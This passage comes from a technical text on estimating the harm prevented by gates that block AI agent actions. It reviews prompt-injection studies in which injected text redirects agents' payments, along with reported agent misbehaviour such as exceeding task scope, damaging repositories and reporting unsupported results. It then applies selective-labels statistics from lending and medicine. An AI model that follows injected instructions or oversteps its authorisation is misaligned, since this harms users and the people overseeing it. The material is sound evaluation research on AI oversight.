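An evaluator can estimate the average difference in harm with and without a gate by running the same tasks both ways and counting harms at the end. This doesn't require knowing what any particular blocked action would have done. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) used this method for AttriGuard, a gate against prompt injection. AttriGuard compares the call an agent proposes with the one it would make if outside text had less influence on it. If the calls match, the proposed call runs automatically. Otherwise, it can go to further review.

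Ahad and colleagues tested the gate on 14 tasks. The outside text was either clean, in agreement with the user, or in conflict with the user, for example by naming a different person to receive a payment. They ran each combination of task and text type five times with the gate on and five times with it off, for 420 runs in total. With conflicting text, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without the gate and 2 of 70 with it, a difference of 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 43). The gate may therefore have prevented between about 3 and 30 unauthorised outcomes per 70 runs. The interval is wide because repeated runs of the same task tend to turn out alike, so Ahad and colleagues treated the 14 tasks, not the 70 runs, as the independent observations.

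With conflicting text, the gate blocked 13 proposals that would have led to the unauthorised outcome, and in 12 of those cases the agent went on to do what the user had authorised. But the gate also blocked 9 proposals that matched the user's authorisation, and all 9 of those runs ended without the authorised outcome. Anthropic, by contrast, describes a false positive in auto mode as leading to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another path. Both may be true of their own systems, since an agent that can't install one software package may find another, but there is no acceptable substitute for the person the user asked it to pay. Nine cases on a handful of tasks are also too few to give a general rate.

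Across all runs with conflicting text, the authorised outcome occurred 38 times out of 70 without the gate and 47 times with it, but the interval for that difference includes zero. When the outside text was harmless, the unauthorised outcome never occurred, with or without the gate. The authorised outcome occurred in somewhat fewer of these runs with the gate than without it (35 against 41 for clean text, and 52 against 60 for text that agreed with the user). Those differences could be due to chance. If they are real, whether the gate is worth having depends on how often its agents meet conflicting text, which a laboratory study can't establish.

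Ahad and colleagues found another way a block can affect later actions. In the version of AttriGuard they tested, some interventions caused the next calls to run without the usual check. This happened to 18 of the 168 sensitive calls in runs with the gate on. Fifteen of the 18 did what the user had authorised, two produced the unauthorised outcome, and one did neither. Only two runs with the gate on ended in the unauthorised outcome, so this fault may account for both. They found the fault only after the experiment and attribute it to that version. They also re-ran single decisions while replaying the rest of the session unchanged, which comes closer to measuring a step outcome.

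In OSGuard, the gate looked much better on single actions than over whole tasks. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan took ordinary desktop tasks and changed the environment so that an easy way to finish would do damage. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, and deleting the entire browsing history would also remove entries that should stay. The best gate they tested, a prompted Gemini 3 Pro Preview, correctly classified 79.9% of single actions in a separate test. Over 45 full tasks, the agent finished unsafely in 17 (37.8%) without the gate and 15 (33.3%) with it. It finished safely in 28 (62.2%) either way.

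The figure stayed at 62.2%, but some runs ended differently with the gate. It turned one unsafe run into a safe success and halted another unsafe run after its retries ran out, but it also halted one run that had succeeded without it. Counting every halted run as a prevented harm would give two prevented harms, although only one of the halted runs had been unsafe without the gate. These changes are so few that ordinary variation between runs could explain them all. The gate also did worse on actions taken from these modified tasks than on single actions overall, so the weak result is probably due more to missed dangers than to rerouting.

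Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, tested a system that gives a coding agent extra instructions drawn from records of past failures. The system never intercepts an action, but its evaluation is a useful model for a session-level comparison. Dai and Wang ran 100 tasks three times with the instructions and three times without, always from a fresh copy of the same code repository. Each task contained one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. Three reviewers then looked for abnormal behaviour, a broad category that includes exceeding the task's scope, damaging the repository and reporting unsupported results. They found it in 207 of 300 runs without the instructions and 80 of 300 with them.

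The reviewers also classified each of the 300 guarded runs by its effect relative to the baseline. They recorded 129 safety gains, where AgentGuard prevented abnormal behaviour that occurred without it, and 7 safety losses, where it introduced abnormal behaviour. The net gain of 122 is close to the drop of 127 in the raw counts. In 29 of the 129 gains, the agent also left legitimate work undone, and in another 25 runs it did so with no gain in safety. An evaluator of a gate could use the same categories and count the 9 harmful workarounds in the invented example as safety losses.

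The labels for individual runs are less reliable than the totals. A language model can take different actions on two runs of the same task with the same setup, so an abnormal action in the baseline run doesn't prove that the guarded run would have contained it. The reviewers could also see from the traces which runs had the extra instructions, and this may have influenced their judgments, although they usually agreed with each other.

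### Which outcome to estimate

The effect of one command is usually easier to work out than what a language model would have done over the next hour. A reviewer who can see the command and the state of the system can often tell whether a deletion would have removed the only copy of a file. In the sections that follow, prevented harm, block precision and recall therefore refer to the step outcome, unless the text specifies the session outcome.

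Session outcomes have the advantage that the log can record them after a block as well as after an approval. If two groups of actions are alike except that the gate blocked one group, an evaluator can compare how their sessions ended, for example just above and just below the gate's cutoff. Step outcomes don't allow this comparison because blocked steps have no observed outcome. But a company that has only an estimate of $H$ still has to subtract $D$ to find how much harm its gate prevented. In the invented example, even a perfect estimate of the step outcomes would give 270, which is 63 too many.

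## Filling in missing outcomes from similar executed actions

One way to estimate $H$, the number of harmful actions among those blocked, is to assume that the blocked actions would have caused harm as often as similar executed actions did. If the gate blocked 60 deletions, and a quarter of the similar deletions that ran destroyed something valuable, the estimate is 15. Lenders have used this method on refused loan applications since the 1970s. In a few cases, a lender gave loans to people it would normally have refused, so researchers could compare the estimates with those people's actual repayment records.

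### The assumption and two estimators

For every kind of action $x$ that the gate blocked, as described by the recorded features $X$, the method requires

$$P(Y^*=1 \mid X=x, B=1) = P(Y^*=1 \mid X=x, B=0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(B=0 \mid X=x) > 0.$$

The equation means that among actions that look alike in the log, the blocked ones were no more dangerous than the executed ones. Statisticians call outcomes that meet this condition "missing at random". Despite the name, the gate can block deletions far more often than downloads, as long as its decisions are unrelated to harm within each kind of action. The inequality is the positivity condition, which requires that some actions of each kind were executed.

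An evaluator can then estimate $H$ by imputation or by reweighting. Imputation fits a model $\hat m(x)$ of how often executed actions with features $x$ caused harm, and adds up its predictions for the blocked actions:

$$\hat H_{\text{imputation}} = \sum_{i:\,B_i=1} \hat m(X_i).$$

Reweighting counts the harms that did occur, but gives each executed action a weight equal to the number of blocked actions it has to represent:

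$$\hat H_{\text{reweighting}} = \sum_{i:\,B_i=0} \frac{1-\hat e(X_i)}{\hat e(X_i)}\,Y_i,$$

where $\hat e(x)$ is the estimated share of actions with features $x$ that ran.

Here is a small invented case, separate from the 90,000 actions, with only two types of action:

| Type | Proposed | Blocked | Executed | Executed harms | Executed harm rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 900 | 100 | 800 | 8 | 1% | 100/800 = 0.125 |
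| Deletions | 100 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 25% | 60/40 = 1.5 |

Imputation estimates that 1% of the 100 blocked downloads and 25% of the 60 blocked deletions would have been harmful, or 1 + 15 = 16 actions. Reweighting counts each of the 8 harmful executed downloads as 0.125 and each of the 10 harmful executed deletions as 1.5, which also gives 16. Estimated block precision is therefore 16/160, or 10%. An evaluator who ignored action type would apply the overall harm rate among executed actions, 18/840, to all 160 blocked actions and estimate that about 3 were harmful.

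Nearly all of this estimate depends on 40 executed deletions. With 10 harms in 40, the 95% confidence interval for the harm rate runs from about 14% to 40%, so the blocked deletions might include from 9 to 24 harmful ones. If the gate had let only 2 of the 100 deletions run, each would have represented 49 blocked ones, and a single harm would have added 49 to the estimate. *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026) addresses the same problem for card payments at banks that process few transactions by pulling those banks' estimated rates towards a common value. This makes the weights more stable but, as Dhama points out, doesn't make the underlying assumption true.

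With many recorded features, the evaluator has to fit statistical models, and the two estimates can differ. Imputation goes wrong if the model of harm is wrong, and reweighting goes wrong if the model of the gate's decisions is wrong. A combined estimator, called doubly robust, adds a correction to the imputed total:

$$\hat H_{\text{DR}} = \sum_{i:\,B_i=1} \hat m(X_i) + \sum_{i:\,B_i=0} \frac{1-\hat e(X_i)}{\hat e(X_i)}\,\bigl(Y_i - \hat m(X_i)\bigr).$$

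In large samples, this gives the right answer if either model is right. Suppose the harm model ignores action type and predicts a harm rate of 18/840, about 2.1%, for every action. Imputation alone gives 3.4 harms. But the model predicts 9.1 too few harms among the executed deletions and 9.1 too many among the executed downloads. The correction is therefore 1.5 × 9.1 − 0.125 × 9.1, or about 12.6, which brings the total back to 16. The correction doesn't help if the blocked deletions were more dangerous than the executed ones for a reason missing from the log, because both models use the same log.

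### Reject inference in lending

Lenders call this problem reject inference. A lender building a new scorecard, a model that predicts which applicants will default, has repayment records only for applicants its old rules accepted. Lenders and their consultants have tried several ways to fill in the missing outcomes for rejected applicants.

In extrapolation, a lender fits a model to the accepted applicants, predicts each refused applicant's chance of default, and labels those above a cutoff as defaulters. The lender then fits the new scorecard to all applicants, using both observed and imputed outcomes. Labelling by cutoff would make an estimate of $H$ unreliable. In the two-type case, the chances of harm are 1% and 25%, so a 50% cutoff would count every blocked action as harmless. An evaluator should add up the predicted probabilities instead.

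Reweighting, which lenders also call augmentation, sorts applicants into bands by how likely the old rules were to accept them. If a band contains 80 accepted and 20 refused applicants, each accepted applicant counts as 100/80 = 1.25 people. In the formula for $H$, each accepted applicant's weight would be 20/80 = 0.25, because that weight represents only the refused applicants.

Parcelling also uses bands, but the analyst may assume that refused applicants would have defaulted more often than accepted ones in the same band. If an evaluator assumed that blocked actions were twice as dangerous as executed ones of the same type, the estimate in the two-type case would rise from 16 to 32 and block precision from 10% to 20%. That may be more realistic than assuming equal danger, but the factor of two comes from the evaluator's judgment, and data from executed actions can't confirm it.

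Hand and Henley (1993), in *Can reject inference ever work?*, reviewed these methods and objected that accepted applicants alone can't supply the missing information. In the notation used here, with a refusal as $B = 1$ and a default as $Y^* = 1$,

$$P(Y^*=1 \mid x) = P(Y^*=1 \mid x, B=0)\,P(B=0 \mid x) + P(Y^*=1 \mid x, B=1)\,P(B=1 \mid x).$$

A lender's records provide everything on the right-hand side except $P(Y^*=1 \mid x, B=1)$, the default rate among refused applicants. Setting it equal to the rate among accepted applicants is an assumption that more repayment records can't test. The assumption fails, for example, if the old rules turned away people with recent court judgments for debt and the new data leave judgments out. Refused applicants would then be more likely to have a judgment against them than accepted applicants of the same age and income, and would default more often.

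### Two tests with real outcomes for rejected applicants

Crook and Banasik (2002) examined how much this matters in practice in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, using unusually good data. In 1997 a British lender accepted virtually everyone who applied for one of its products, so that it could learn about the whole population of applicants. The dataset covers 12,208 people and records whom the lender would normally have refused. Crook and Banasik fitted models to applicants the lender would normally have accepted, then tested them on 4,069 applicants, including some it would normally have refused.

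The performance measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. A model fitted only to accepted applicants scored 0.782, and one fitted to all applicants scored 0.784, so reject inference could have raised the AUC by at most 0.002. Reweighting scored 0.777, slightly worse than the model fitted only to accepted applicants.

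Crook and Banasik also simulated a much stricter lender that accepted only the best fifth of the English and Welsh applicants. A model fitted to that fifth classified 89% of similar applicants correctly, but only 70% of all applicants. Reweighting lowered the AUC on all applicants from 0.782 to 0.737, and extrapolation made so little difference that they call it "both useless and harmless". Good accuracy on executed actions is therefore weak evidence that a gate's harm model works on blocked ones.

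These tests assessed how applicants were ranked, but evaluating a gate requires a count. Underestimating every refused case's risk by the same factor can leave the ranking intact, but it makes an estimate of $H$ too low. In the stricter simulation in Crook and Banasik's data, 10.8% of accepted applicants were bad payers, compared with 39.0% of the rest. Assuming the accepted rate for refused applicants would have missed nearly three-quarters of the bad payers among them. Using recorded features to estimate their risk would remove some of this error.

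Accuracy did improve when Crook and Banasik used outside information, the true share of bad payers among all applicants, to set the cutoff. In the stricter simulation, it rose from 70.2% to 72.6%, close to the 73.5% of a model fitted to everyone. For a gate, knowing the share $\pi$ of proposed actions that are harmful would be enough to calculate $H = \pi N - R$, where $N$ is the number of proposed actions and $R$ is residual harm. In the invented example of 90,000 actions, $\pi$ is 0.5%, which gives 450 harms in total. Subtracting the 180 executed harms gives $H = 270$.

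Medical researchers sometimes know how common a disease is in a whole population, including people who were never tested. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) studied 54,746 British women under 45, of whom 51% had a mammogram within ten years. About 3% of the tested women were diagnosed with breast cancer. The published rate for all such women is about 2%, which implies a rate of roughly 1% among those not tested, a third of the rate among tested women. The paper builds the published rate into its model as a constraint. A company would have to find the corresponding rate for its own agents outside the gate's log.

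In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) ran a newer test using small loans in Spain from the company Monedo. The data include 39,579 accepted applications, 18,047 refused ones, and 1,967 that Monedo approved at random. Among the randomly approved borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those Monedo had chosen. Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, so if these rates are typical, about 73% to 84% of the people it refused would have fallen that far behind.

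Kozodoi and colleagues trained scorecards in several ways and tested them on the random sample. Ignoring refused applicants gave an AUC of 0.798, while extrapolation, reweighting and parcelling all gave between 0.803 and 0.804. Labelling every refused applicant as bad gave 0.668, although most of those labels were probably correct. Their own method gave 0.817. It labels refused applicants over several rounds, leaving out those who least resemble accepted applicants and those so similar that they would add little.

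That filtering step accounted for the largest part of the gain, but an evaluator estimating $H$ can't use it. A lender can train a good scorecard without the applicants whose outcomes are hardest to guess, but an evaluator who drops the blocked actions least like any executed action leaves them out of the count, and they may well include the most harmful ones.

Kozodoi and colleagues had more success with a related task, estimating how well a new scorecard would perform before using it. Their AUC estimates were typically off by 0.123 when they ignored refused applicants and by 0.128 when they used reweighting. A method they call Bayesian evaluation reduced the error to 0.011. It assigns each refused applicant a probability of default, for example from the scorecard already in use, and draws random outcomes with those probabilities. It then calculates the new scorecard's performance and averages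 the result over many draws. They estimate that better evaluation would add $29.27 of profit to an average loan of $375, compared with $2.97 from better training.

An evaluator could do the same for a gate by treating the approver's risk scores as probabilities and adding them up over the blocked actions. This is imputation with the approver's scores in place of $\hat m$, so it works only if those scores are accurate for blocked actions. In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulations, the typical error in the predicted default rate was 20 percentage points when refused applicants were ignored and 9 with this method. But a gate's block precision might be 10%, and an error of nine points would be nearly as large as that.

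### Fraud screening and unnoticed harm

Card payments are closer to agent actions than loans are, because harm is rare and nobody checks most of what goes through. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how a screening system gets its labels. Hand-written rules first block payments that look clearly fraudulent, and these are never confirmed as fraud. A model then scores the payments that went through. Investigators phone the cardholders behind the few most suspicious payments and record whether each payment was fraudulent. Cardholders report some other frauds themselves, often weeks later. If nobody disputes a payment for long enough, perhaps a month, the company counts it as genuine.

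The labels are also biased because frauds that cardholders overlook enter the training data as genuine payments, and because investigators mainly label payments that the model has already flagged. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues recommend training one model on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed labels, then combining their predictions. They tested this approach on more than 75 million payments.

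To illustrate how few labels survive, Dhama imagines a card network with 10,000 fraudulent payments in a month. The network declines 4,000 of them, nobody reports another 2,000, and 1,500 reports arrive too late for training. About 200 of the remaining 2,500 carry the wrong label, so the model learns from roughly 2,300 correctly labelled frauds. Dhama's correction starts from the probability of observing a payment's label,

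$$q(x) = P(\text{authorised}) \times P(\text{reported} \mid \text{authorised}) \times P(\text{in time} \mid \text{reported}),$$

with each factor depending on the payment's features, and weights observed labels by $1/q(x)$.

A company running an agent gate has the same problem if it records an executed action as harmless whenever nobody complains. In the two-type case, suppose someone noticed only half the harm from executed deletions. The true harm rate would be 50%, and the estimate for the 60 blocked deletions should be 30 harmful ones instead of 15. An evaluator should therefore check a random sample of executed actions for unnoticed damage before using them to fill in the missing outcomes of blocked actions.

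### Retraining on outcomes the model selected

Companies also use recorded outcomes to retrain the model that makes the decisions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves with a very small example that this retraining can confirm the model's mistakes. Performative prediction is the study of models that change the population they make predictions about, but the example holds even when the population stays the same.

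In the example, every applicant would repay. One feature, $x$, equals 1 for 10% of applicants and −1 for the other 90%. The model estimates the chance of repayment as $\sigma(\theta x) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta x})$, where the parameter $\theta$ ranges from 0 to $B_{\max}$. The lender accepts applicants whose estimated chance is at least 50%. When $\theta$ is positive, the lender accepts applicants with $x = 1$ and refuses everyone else.

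If the lender could train on everyone's outcomes, the best available value would be $\theta = 0$, which gives every applicant a 50% chance of repaying and accepts them all. But the lender sees outcomes only for accepted applicants, who all have $x = 1$ and all repay. $B_{\max}$ fits them best, so retraining gives the other 90% the lowest chance of repaying that the model allows. More data would not help, because every new outcome comes from someone with $x = 1$.

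An agent gate could get stuck in the same way. Suppose it blocks all uploads to unfamiliar servers, and the uploads it allows turn out to be harmless. Retraining on executed actions can then reinforce the gate's distinction between familiar and unfamiliar servers, whether or not the blocked uploads were dangerous. If the company fills in the missing outcomes with the retrained model's risk scores, it will calculate a high block precision that mostly reflects the gate's earlier decisions.

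Valdrighi and colleagues propose assigning refused applicants a range of possible repayment rates and training against the worst case within it. In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants each, their final model was closer to one trained on complete outcomes than a model trained only on accepted applicants was. A doubly robust estimator diverged. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest this may be because the estimator assumes that every applicant has some chance of getting a loan (positivity), while a fixed threshold gives applicants below it no chance. Their own method depends on knowing how quickly repayment rates can change between similar applicants, which can't be established from accepted applicants alone. In one version of the experiment, they estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

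### Which agent logs could satisfy the assumption

This method best suits a gate where a model decides which actions to approve and a log stores everything the model received. For example, if the log contained the exact input to auto mode's classifier, the classifier couldn't have relied on anything missing from the log, so its blocks would be unrelated to harm once the evaluator accounted for the whole input.

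Classifiers usually make the same decision on identical inputs. If this always holds, $P(B=0 \mid X=x)$ is either 0 or 1, and no blocked action has an exact counterpart that ran. To find counterparts, the evaluator has to describe actions more coarsely, which may group actions that aren't equally dangerous, such as force-pushes that a user asked for and ones that the agent initiated.

In the invented example of 90,000 actions, 30% of blocked actions were harmful, but only 180 of the 89,100 executed actions caused harm. If the executed actions that resembled the blocked ones were equally dangerous, there could be at most 600 of them. The evaluator would need very good features to pick out such a small group, and would badly underestimate $H$ without them. For instance, if the closest matches caused harm 2% of the time, the estimate would be 18 instead of 270.

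The comparison is more reliable when the gate's decisions changed for a reason unrelated to danger. Suppose a company replaces its classifier in July, and the new one allows a kind of upload that the old one always blocked. The uploads that run in July are good evidence about those blocked in June, provided that the agents and their tasks stayed the same. Blocks caused by a server timeout may also have little to do with danger, but the estimate for them will probably still be too low, because the similar actions that ran all passed the approver's check, which some of the timed-out actions would have failed.

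This method fails for fixed deny rules because none of the actions they cover ever run. Logs of human decisions usually include executed actions to compare with, but they often omit the reason for a block. A user may deny a deletion because they remember that the folder holds the only copy of a dataset, while the log shows only the command and the denial. The same gap can arise when the reviewer is a model that can look things up. If a company kept the decisions of OpenAI's reviewer for Codex but not the results of its read-only checks, two requests could look identical in the log even though the checks had shown that one of them would overwrite somebody's work.

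## When the block rested on information the log does not hold

Suppose an agent asks to delete a database, and an engineer blocks the request because she knows the database has no backup. The log records the command and her decision, but not whether the database has a backup. An evaluator who estimates the missing outcome from deletions that look the same in the log will be using deletions the engineer allowed mostly because she knew a backup existed.

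### What the missing fact does to the estimate

The following figures are invented and separate from the example of 90,000 actions. Deleting a database causes harm 5% of the time if it has a backup and 50% of the time if it doesn't.

| | Requests | Blocked | Harmful among the blocked (hidden) | Executed | Executed harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup exists | 800 | 80 | 4 | 720 | 36 |
| No backup | 200 | 180 | 90 | 20 | 10 |
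| Total | 1,000 | 260 | 94 | 740 | 46 |

The log contains the totals but not the hidden column. The harm rate among executed deletions is 46/740, or 6.2%, so imputation and reweighting both estimate that 16 of the 260 blocked deletions were harmful. The true number is 94, which makes block precision 36% rather than the estimated 6%.

If the company keeps an inventory of its backups, the evaluator can add backup status to the log and get the right answer, since 5% of 80 plus 50% of 180 is 94. But the company has to record backup status for every request, whether executed or blocked. If the engineer writes "no backup" only when she denies a request, no executed deletion will carry that note, and the evaluator will again have nothing to compare the blocked ones with.

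### Modelling blocking and harm together

When nobody can recover the missing fact, an evaluator can try to infer its influence from the pattern of blocks and harms. The economist James Heckman developed models of this kind in the 1970s. They use one equation for the decision and another for the outcome:

$$B_i = 1 \text{ if } W_i^\top\delta + U_i > 0, \qquad\qquad Y^*_i = 1 \text{ if } X_i^\top\beta + V_i > 0,$$

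with $Y^*_i$ observed only when $B_i = 0$. Here $X_i$ contains the recorded features that predict harm, and $W_i$ contains those that predict blocking. The error terms $U_i$ and $V_i$ stand for everything the log leaves out. A missing backup raises both, so they have a positive correlation, $\rho$. If they were independent, blocked and executed actions with the same features would be equally dangerous, and imputation would work.

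For deletions that all look alike in the log, the correlation can't be estimated from the blocks and harms alone. The log gives two numbers, the block rate and the executed harm rate, but the model has three unknowns, namely a threshold for blocking, a threshold for harm, and $\rho$. If both errors follow a normal distribution, each row below fits the 260 blocks and 46 executed harms perfectly:

| Assumed correlation $\rho$ | Harmful among the 260 blocked |
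|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 39 |
| 0.64 | 94 |

When the features vary, the assumed shape of the equations is enough to produce an estimate, but Balachandar and colleagues note that it identifies the model only weakly. A more reliable estimate needs a variable that changes the chance of a block but has no effect on harm. Economists call this condition an exclusion restriction, because the variable is included in $W$ but excluded from $X$. Random assignment to a stricter or more lenient approver could provide such a variable.

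Another candidate is the approver's workload. Suppose that in busy hours the engineer looks into fewer requests and blocks only 130 out of every 1,000, half as many of each type, and executed harms rise from 46 to 93. If busy hours bring the same mix of requests, the 130 additional blocks in quiet hours must have stopped 47 harmful deletions. That is about 36% of those blocks, far above the 6.2% rate. The comparison fails if, for example, the hours are busy because something has broken and agents are attempting riskier repairs.

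The comparison also leaves out the 130 requests that the engineer blocks even when busy. Any estimate of their harm rate depends on the assumed error distribution. A model with normal errors fits all four numbers (the two block rates and the two counts of executed harm) with $\rho$ at about 0.78, but its estimate of 137 harmful deletions among the 260 blocked in quiet hours is much too high, even though the workload variable is valid here. The model assumes that a continuous, bell-shaped hidden factor drives both blocking and harm, but the real factor is binary: a backup either exists or doesn't.

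### Dropping the normal distribution

*Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (Khan, Tamer and Yao, 2025) proposes an estimator that doesn't assume a particular error distribution and remains practical with many recorded features. It first estimates which features affect the decision, fitting a flexible curve in place of the normal one. It then estimates which features affect the outcome, using only cases with a recorded outcome and comparing those with similar scores in both equations, so that differences in how selectively cases were let through aren't attributed to a feature. The method still assumes that the errors are independent of the recorded features.

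In simulations with 28 unknown coefficients in each equation, Khan and colleagues compared this estimator with standard ones that assume normal errors. When the true errors were heavily skewed, the biases of the coefficients under maximum likelihood, the usual method, added up to 0.43 with 50,000 cases and 0.39 with 100,000. For the version of the new estimator that uses flexible curves throughout, the total fell from 0.09 to 0.05. With normal errors and 50,000 cases, both methods had a total bias of about 0.03. When the errors were bounded, however, maximum likelihood had the smaller overall error (0.28 against 0.32 with 50,000 cases), even though the errors were not normal.

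Khan and colleagues also applied the estimator to 2.6 million police stops in Nashville. Officers searched the person or vehicle in 4.2% of stops, and only a search can show whether somebody was carrying drugs, weapons or other contraband. Khan and colleagues used police precinct as the excluded variable, assuming that it affects whether officers search but not whether people carry contraband. The estimates suggest that officers were more likely to search Black people than white people in otherwise similar stops, but that race made almost no difference to the chance of finding contraband. These conclusions depend on the assumption about precincts, which is doubtful because people in some neighbourhoods may carry contraband more often. A company that used an agent's team as the excluded variable would have the same problem, since teams give their agents different work.

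This estimator's coefficients describe how strongly each feature predicts harm, but they are not enough to estimate $H$, the number of harmful actions among those blocked. That also requires knowing how the errors are distributed among blocked actions, which have no observed outcomes. The evaluator would need conditions in which nearly every action of this kind ran, or would have to assume an error distribution after all.

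### Adding facts from outside the log

Balachandar and colleagues bring in medical knowledge instead. Rewritten for a gate, their model gives each action a risk score that includes an unrecorded part $U_i$, and the same score drives both harm and blocking:

$$r_i = X_i^\top\beta + U_i, \qquad P(Y^*_i=1) = \sigma(r_i), \qquad P(B_i=1) = \sigma(\alpha r_i + X_i^\top\beta_\Delta),$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The parameter $\alpha$ measures how steeply blocking increases with risk, and $\beta_\Delta$ captures departures from risk, such as a policy of blocking all production deployments. With a continuous outcome and normal errors, the model is equivalent to Heckman's.

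Besides the prevalence constraint, which uses the published rate of disease, Balachandar and colleagues use an expertise constraint. It sets some entries of $\beta_\Delta$ to zero, so that those features can affect the decision only through risk. In their study of mammograms, a woman's height may affect her risk of breast cancer, but doctors have no other reason to consider it when deciding whom to test. The constraint does not apply to age, because British screening policy invites women aged 50 to 70 whatever their individual risk.

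They fitted the model to seven features of the 54,746 women and set the share who would be diagnosed to 2%. Among tested women, 6.0% of those in the fifth with the highest estimated risk had a diagnosis, compared with 1.8% in the lowest fifth. For untested women, they used diagnoses at a later visit, and the rates were 4.1% and 1.6%. This is unusually direct evidence about people with no original outcome, although it covers only those who came back.

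Balachandar and colleagues had also withheld family history from the model to see whether its estimate of unrecorded factors would reflect it. Among the fifth of women with the highest estimates, 15.6% had a family history of breast cancer, compared with 7.5% in the lowest fifth. Without the prevalence constraint, the model's estimates of cancer risk rose and then fell with age, which contradicts the medical literature. Younger women who get tested are unusually likely to have cancer, and the unconstrained model treated them as typical of their age.

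These checks support the model's ranking of women by risk more than its estimate of the total number of cases. That total depends on the 2% prevalence entered at the start, so any error in the prevalence carries over into the estimate. The same holds when an evaluator calculates $H = \pi N - R$ for a gate. In the example of 90,000 actions, the true prevalence of 0.5% gives 270 harmful blocks, but 0.4% would give 180 and 0.6% would give 360. The model can accept an approximate prevalence, but the estimate of $H$ will then be correspondingly uncertain.

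Agent actions have no equivalent of a cancer registry. A company's incident rate from before it installed the gate is a poor substitute, because the agents have probably changed since then and some incidents went unnoticed. Rates from other companies or from benchmarks would reflect a different mix of actions. A better source would be a random sample of the company's own proposed actions, which engineers investigate in detail or run on disposable copies of its systems. Deleting a copy of a database would do no visible damage, though, so someone would still have to find out whether the original had a backup. The sample would also need to be large, because harmful actions are rare. With 10,000 actions and a true rate of 0.5%, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.4% to 0.7%.

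The expertise constraint is easier to adapt, but an evaluator has to choose carefully which features to treat as affecting a block only through the harm the action would do. The size of a deleted file might be one such feature. Whether the user asked for the deletion is not, because approvers such as Anthropic's classifier consider authorisation separately from harm.

### Treating agreement as a label

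For some kinds of action, approvers almost always block, so few or no outcomes exist. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest using the experts' agreement as a substitute for outcomes in such cases. Applied to a gate, their method has four steps:

1. Fit a model of the approvers' decisions, $P(B=0 \mid X=x)$. The log holds a decision for every action, so this step has no missing labels.
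2. Find the actions whose estimated chance of running is below a small number $\varepsilon$, such as 0.05.
3. Label those actions as harmful, on the grounds that the approvers agree about them.
4. Train a harm model on these labels together with the observed outcomes, reweighting the data if needed to correct for the remaining selection.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where workers decide which reports to investigate. The data covered 83,311 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with more than 800 variables for each. For investigated reports, the outcome was whether the child was placed outside the home within two years. When the model predicted with near certainty that workers would dismiss a report, the method labelled it as not leading to placement.

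On the real data, the additional labels made no difference to overall performance, probably because few dismissals were predictable enough to qualify. De-Arteaga and colleagues then altered the data so that workers confidently dismissed many reports and were always right to do so. A model trained only on observed outcomes did poorly on the dismissed reports, which testing on investigated reports alone didn't reveal. Adding the labels fixed the problem. The method can therefore help when experts are right, but this experiment can't show how often they are, because it assumed they always were.

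The assumption is harder to defend for a gate. If few reports lead to placement, labelling a dismissed one as safe will usually be correct even if the workers have little skill. Harmful agent actions are also rare, but the method labels the actions approvers agree to block as harmful, so rarity makes those labels more likely to be wrong. An approver may also have good reason to block an action that probably wouldn't cause harm. Suppose approvers block 98 of 100 similar force-pushes, and 20 of those 98 would have destroyed somebody's work. Blocking all of them may be sensible, since a short delay is much less harmful than lost work, but the method would label all 98 as harmful instead of 20.

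Agreement doesn't help with the missing backup either. The engineer blocks only 26% of the deletions that look alike in the log, so none of them reach the threshold. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that their method neither solves nor worsens the problem of unrecorded information. It is useful when positivity fails.

Approvers can also agree because they share a mistake. If everyone assumes that a server called "prod-copy" is the live production system, they will block every deletion on it, and the method will label harmless deletions as harmful. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that records of decisions can't distinguish a shared error from shared knowledge. To detect agreement that comes from one person's habits, they estimate how much the predicted decision would change if one expert's past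 cases counted slightly more, and exclude cases where one or a few experts account for most of the influence.

That check helps little when a single model makes every decision. A classifier that blocks the same command a thousand times has repeated one judgment, and its consistency is not evidence of whether other approvers would agree. Adding a second model would help only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

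### How selection can reverse a risk ranking

Unrecorded information can make blocked actions look too safe, and it can also make a model rank the wrong actions as dangerous. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, show this misranking for acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions in which blood flow to the heart suddenly falls. Doctors confirm it with an invasive test. Some forms, including certain heart attacks, leave clear traces on an electrocardiogram (ECG), but unstable angina, another form, can occur with a normal ECG.

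Suppose that 10% of patients have a form that the ECG can't detect, whatever their ECG looks like. Doctors test 90% of patients with an abnormal ECG. They test patients with a normal ECG mainly if something else worries them, such as chest pain, and so test 90% of those with the undetectable form but only 10% of the others. Among 1,000 patients with a normal ECG, they test 90 of the 100 who have this form and 90 of the 900 who don't. The undetectable form is then present in 50% of tested patients with a normal ECG, but in only 10% of those with an abnormal one. A model trained only on ECGs from tested patients may learn to treat a normal ECG as a sign of danger, even though the rate among untested patients with a normal ECG is about 1%.

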